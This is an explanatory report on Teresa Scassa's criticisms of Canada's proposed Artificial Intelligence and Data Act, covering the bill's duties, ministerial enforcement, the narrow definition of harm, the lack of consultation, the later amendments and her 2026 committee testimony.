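Scassa said very little about AIDA at the October 2023 hearing. She said only that she had "very substantial concerns" about it and would take questions, and, in reply to Perkins, that it was "very seriously problematic". She did not give her reasons, and no member asked for them.

Members did ask other witnesses about AIDA. Williams asked Geist about search engines and social media. Perkins asked McPhail whether the minister had now properly defined "high-impact". Sébastien Lemire of the Bloc Québécois asked McPhail about a sandbox, a controlled setting for testing new technology before release.

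To learn Scassa's reasons, committee members would have had to read her published work, especially *Regulating AI in Canada* (2023), an article in the Canadian Bar Review. She concluded there that Canada should scrap AIDA and begin a proper consultation.

### AIDA as tabled

AIDA would have covered those who designed, developed, supplied or managed AI systems in international or interprovincial trade. Its definition of an AI system, which Thomasen (2023) quoted in a presentation, covered systems that used neural networks, machine learning "or another technique". The system had to process data related to human activities at least partly autonomously. A few duties applied to AI work in general, but most concerned high-impact systems.

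| Clause | Duty | Left to regulations |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Anyone using anonymized data in AI work must set rules for anonymizing and managing it | How to do so |
| 7 | Anyone responsible for an AI system must assess whether it is high-impact | What "high-impact" means and how to assess it |
| 8 and 9 | Those responsible for a high-impact system must identify and reduce risks of harm or biased output, and monitor the measures they take | What measures to take |
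| 11 | They must publish a description of the system | When and how, and further contents |
| 12 | They must tell the minister if the system causes, or is likely to cause, material harm | How to judge whether harm is material |

"Harm" meant physical or psychological harm, property damage or economic loss suffered by an individual. "Biased output" meant discrimination on the grounds listed in the Canadian Human Rights Act, such as race or sex.

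The industry minister would have enforced the act. He could demand records, order an audit by a third party that the company chose and paid for, and order a company to stop using a high-impact system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. He could delegate these powers to an Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner, but clause 33 made that commissioner a senior official in his own department. Breaches could lead to fines or prosecution. Regulations would set out which breaches carried fines, how large the fines were and how a company could appeal.

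### What she had written about it

The preamble to Bill C-27 promised an "agile" regulatory framework. In her article, Scassa traced the word to software development and argued that the government had misunderstood it. An agile regulator experiments, measures the results and adapts, for instance by running a sandbox. AIDA did not create such a regulator. It left most of its rules to regulations that nobody had written, which made it "almost a regulatory blank cheque". She also warned that parts of the act might never take effect, citing the right to sue under Canada's anti-spam law, which she said still lacked regulations 12 years after Parliament passed that law.

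The government was justified in leaving details to regulation, because generative AI reached the public five months after the minister tabled AIDA, and a cabinet can change regulations faster than Parliament can change an act. But this does not justify asking members to vote on a law without knowing which systems it would cover.

Her second objection was to the minister's role. He would make some of the regulations and enforce the act, while his department also promoted the Canadian AI industry. AIDA let him appoint an advisory committee, but he could choose whether to publish its advice. The act also didn't let individuals or groups file complaints. The minister needed reasonable grounds to suspect a breach before he could order an audit, and without complaints he would probably have depended heavily on what companies reported about themselves.

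She also thought the definition of harm was too narrow, because it covered only individuals and favoured losses that are easy to measure. By contrast, the federal government's own directive on automated decisions considers effects on "individuals or communities". She gave the example of an automated system with racially biased results. One person may lose a job, but the community may also suffer continued poverty and alienation. The bias may also be hard to prove in a single case and become clear only across many cases.

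AIDA dealt with part of this problem. A company would have had to reduce the risk of biased output in a high-impact hiring system even if no rejected applicant could prove a loss. But the duty to notify the minister and the minister's power to stop a system depended on harm, so bias alone would not have triggered either. AIDA's definition of harm left a wider gap for systems that neither discriminate nor hurt an identifiable person. McPhail described one such case to members, recommender systems, which choose what people see online and can gradually make them less tolerant. Scassa's complaint about measurable losses is less convincing, because AIDA included psychological harm, which is hard to measure.

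The rest of her criticism concerned gaps and overlaps:

- AIDA regulated anonymized data without defining it, while the CPPA excluded such data altogether.
- Its rules on bias overlapped with the work of the Canadian Human Rights Commission, which she thought could have had a larger role.
- It exempted everything under the defence minister's control, including software for ordinary hiring. The defence department had made headlines in 2020 for using AI in recruitment.

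Some of these gaps existed because the constitution does not let the federal government regulate provincial governments' in-house AI or business that stays within one province. She therefore wanted it to build agreement with the provinces on common standards. She also proposed more money and powers for existing regulators, and an independent agency, new or existing, to oversee a scheme like AIDA's.

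### The Centre for Digital Rights' five points

Scassa had told members that her own writings and the Centre's report set out many of her concerns. The report was just as hostile to AIDA as her article. The Centre for Digital Rights called the act "foundationally flawed" and made five points:

1. AIDA was "improper and incomplete".
2. It concentrated on harm to individuals and excluded collective harm.
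3. Its language was contradictory and its enforcement powers were fragile.
4. It covered too narrow a range of algorithmic techniques.
5. The government should "go back to the drawing board" and not leave the work to the industry department alone.

Scassa's article supports the second point and the call to start again. It doesn't make the fourth point, which is hard to reconcile with the words "or another technique" in the definition. Her objections to AIDA's scope concerned the organizations and data it left out. The Centre did not want the industry department to redraft the law alone, whereas Scassa concentrated on who would enforce it.

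### Reset, split or pass

At the hearing, McPhail came closest to Scassa's published position. She told the committee that many people had called for "a reset of that bill, rather than a revision". Her brief nonetheless proposed changes, including independent oversight, coverage of law enforcement agencies and new definitions of harm and bias. She offered the Toronto Police Service's AI rules as a model, which sort systems into low, medium and high risk and prohibit some uses. Perkins asked for an outline of the rules.

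Krishnamurthy preferred the European approach, though he thought that law was weak too. He said it presumptively governed all AI systems, including those whose developers had shown the risk to be low, while AIDA "really only governs systems that are high-risk". That slightly understates AIDA's reach, since clause 7 would have made everyone responsible for an AI system assess whether it was high-impact. But a company that decided its system was not high-impact would have had few further duties. He also wanted the law to forbid some uses. Scassa noted in her article that AIDA, unlike the European proposal, banned no technology.

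Scassa regretted that time was divided between the privacy law and AIDA. Geist's suggestion to shelve AIDA or study it separately would have addressed this. The separate House votes that Masse mentioned would have let members pass the privacy law and reject AIDA, but would not have changed how the time was divided.

Witnesses at other hearings disagreed about whether to remove AIDA from the bill, according to openparliament.ca. Ana Brandusescu, an AI governance researcher at McGill University, asked for its removal. Another witness did too, citing Scassa's research to argue that AIDA was "not about agility but lack of substance and credibility". Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, told members that Parliament should enact AIDA as soon as possible, but she too wanted it to cover more than individual harm.

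Civil society groups also campaigned for a new start. Canadian Lawyer's *LEAF one of many organizations asking the federal government to rethink AIDA* quotes a joint letter in which groups objected to the industry department being the "primary or sole drafter" of the bill. OpenMedia later published an appeal to remove AIDA from the bill and consult the public. It is unclear whether Scassa signed either.

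### Did 300 consultations answer the complaint?

Turnbull cited the figure of more than 300 consultations near the end of the meeting, after McPhail had said that AIDA received "virtually no public consultation" before the government put it in the bill. Turnbull did not say when the consultations took place or who took part, and nobody asked.

The critics were objecting to what had happened before June 2022. Scassa wrote that AIDA came as a surprise to many. The prime minister's instructions to the minister, issued six months earlier, had mentioned AI only in connection with standards, innovation and research. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2022) cited her on the lack of warning. Michael Fekete, a technology lawyer at the business firm Osler, shared the complaint made by academics and activists, telling Research Money that there were "certainly no consultations before AIDA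 was introduced".

The later amendments suggest that the hundreds of meetings held after that date improved the bill. But those meetings could not give the public a say in whether Canada needed this kind of act, or whether the industry minister should enforce it. They were also private, not part of an open process that anyone could join. Scassa contrasted AIDA with PIPEDA, which Parliament built around a privacy code that business, government and other groups had already negotiated.

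### What the minister's amendments changed

Walsh reports in *Minister Champagne provides details on proposed amendments to Canada's Bill C-27* that Champagne first described his changes to AIDA in a letter of 4 October 2023. Tech Newsday reported that Scassa told a reporter by email that the letter was only "an outline of what the government has in mind" and called this "frustrating". The draft wording and Champagne's *Guide to Proposed Amendments to AIDA* (2023) followed on 28 November, a month after she testified.

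The amendments partly met one of her objections. They named seven classes of high-impact system, including those used in employment, by courts and by police, as Fasken's *Bill C-27 Federal Government Releases Amendments to Canada's Proposed AI Law* (2023) explains. This narrowed cabinet's discretion, although cabinet could still change the list, according to Bennett Jones' *Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry of Canada Releases Proposed Amendments*. Geist had already questioned the inclusion of search and social media algorithms because he knew of no other country that treated them like AI in health care or policing.

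The amendments did not change the definition of harm, which was still limited to individuals, as shown in Deeth Williams Wall's *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (2023), a marked-up version of AIDA's text. They also lacked an explicit list of banned systems like Europe's, as the researcher Christelle Tessono told members in testimony published on openparliament.ca. No amendment could provide the public consultation that Scassa thought should have come first.

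Ignacio Cofone, a law professor at McGill University, gave the committee replacement wording for the definition of harm. It covered harm to "an individual or community" and added harm to dignity, such as discrimination. His *Brief in support of witness presentation* (2024) cited a March 2023 post by Scassa, "Explaining the AI and Data Act", to support his argument that AI often harms communities. He also wanted people to be able to sue under AIDA.

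Cofone used Scassa's analysis to try to improve AIDA while keeping its general approach, whereas she wanted to scrap the act. His wording would have met much of her objection about collective harm but left enforcement in the minister's department.

### Her return to the committee in 2026

Scassa was finally asked about AIDA on 9 March 2026, when she appeared before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (2026) during a study of AI. Ted Falk, a Conservative, asked where the government's consultation had fallen short. She said there had been no public consultation before the bill appeared, though there might have been discussions behind the scenes. The government published its explanation of AIDA nine months later. By then, she said, misconceptions had made it very difficult to move the bill forward.

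In her opening statement, she also criticized the amended version because its high-impact classes mainly concerned uses of AI that directly affect people, such as hiring and biometrics, even though industrial and manufacturing systems can also pose serious risks. She described AIDA's oversight as limited and mostly "light-touch".

She told members that, judging by the government's signals, AIDA "will not be resurrected", and she expected narrower laws on matters such as privacy and online harms. Bill C-36, tabled three months later, fits that expectation by reforming privacy law without reviving AIDA.

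After AIDA ended, Scassa cited a KPMG survey in which 92% of Canadians thought the country had no AI regulation. She said it had a considerable amount, spread across privacy law, human rights bodies, financial regulators and government directives. Relying on existing regulators is close to what she had recommended in 2023. But she also noted that many of the measures are voluntary, few people know about them, and small businesses struggle to keep track of them.

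She therefore asked for a published plan of the legal reforms Canada needs and a national body to coordinate the regulators. That body could also hear people's concerns about AI systems in government and business, which they had no formal way to raise under AIDA.
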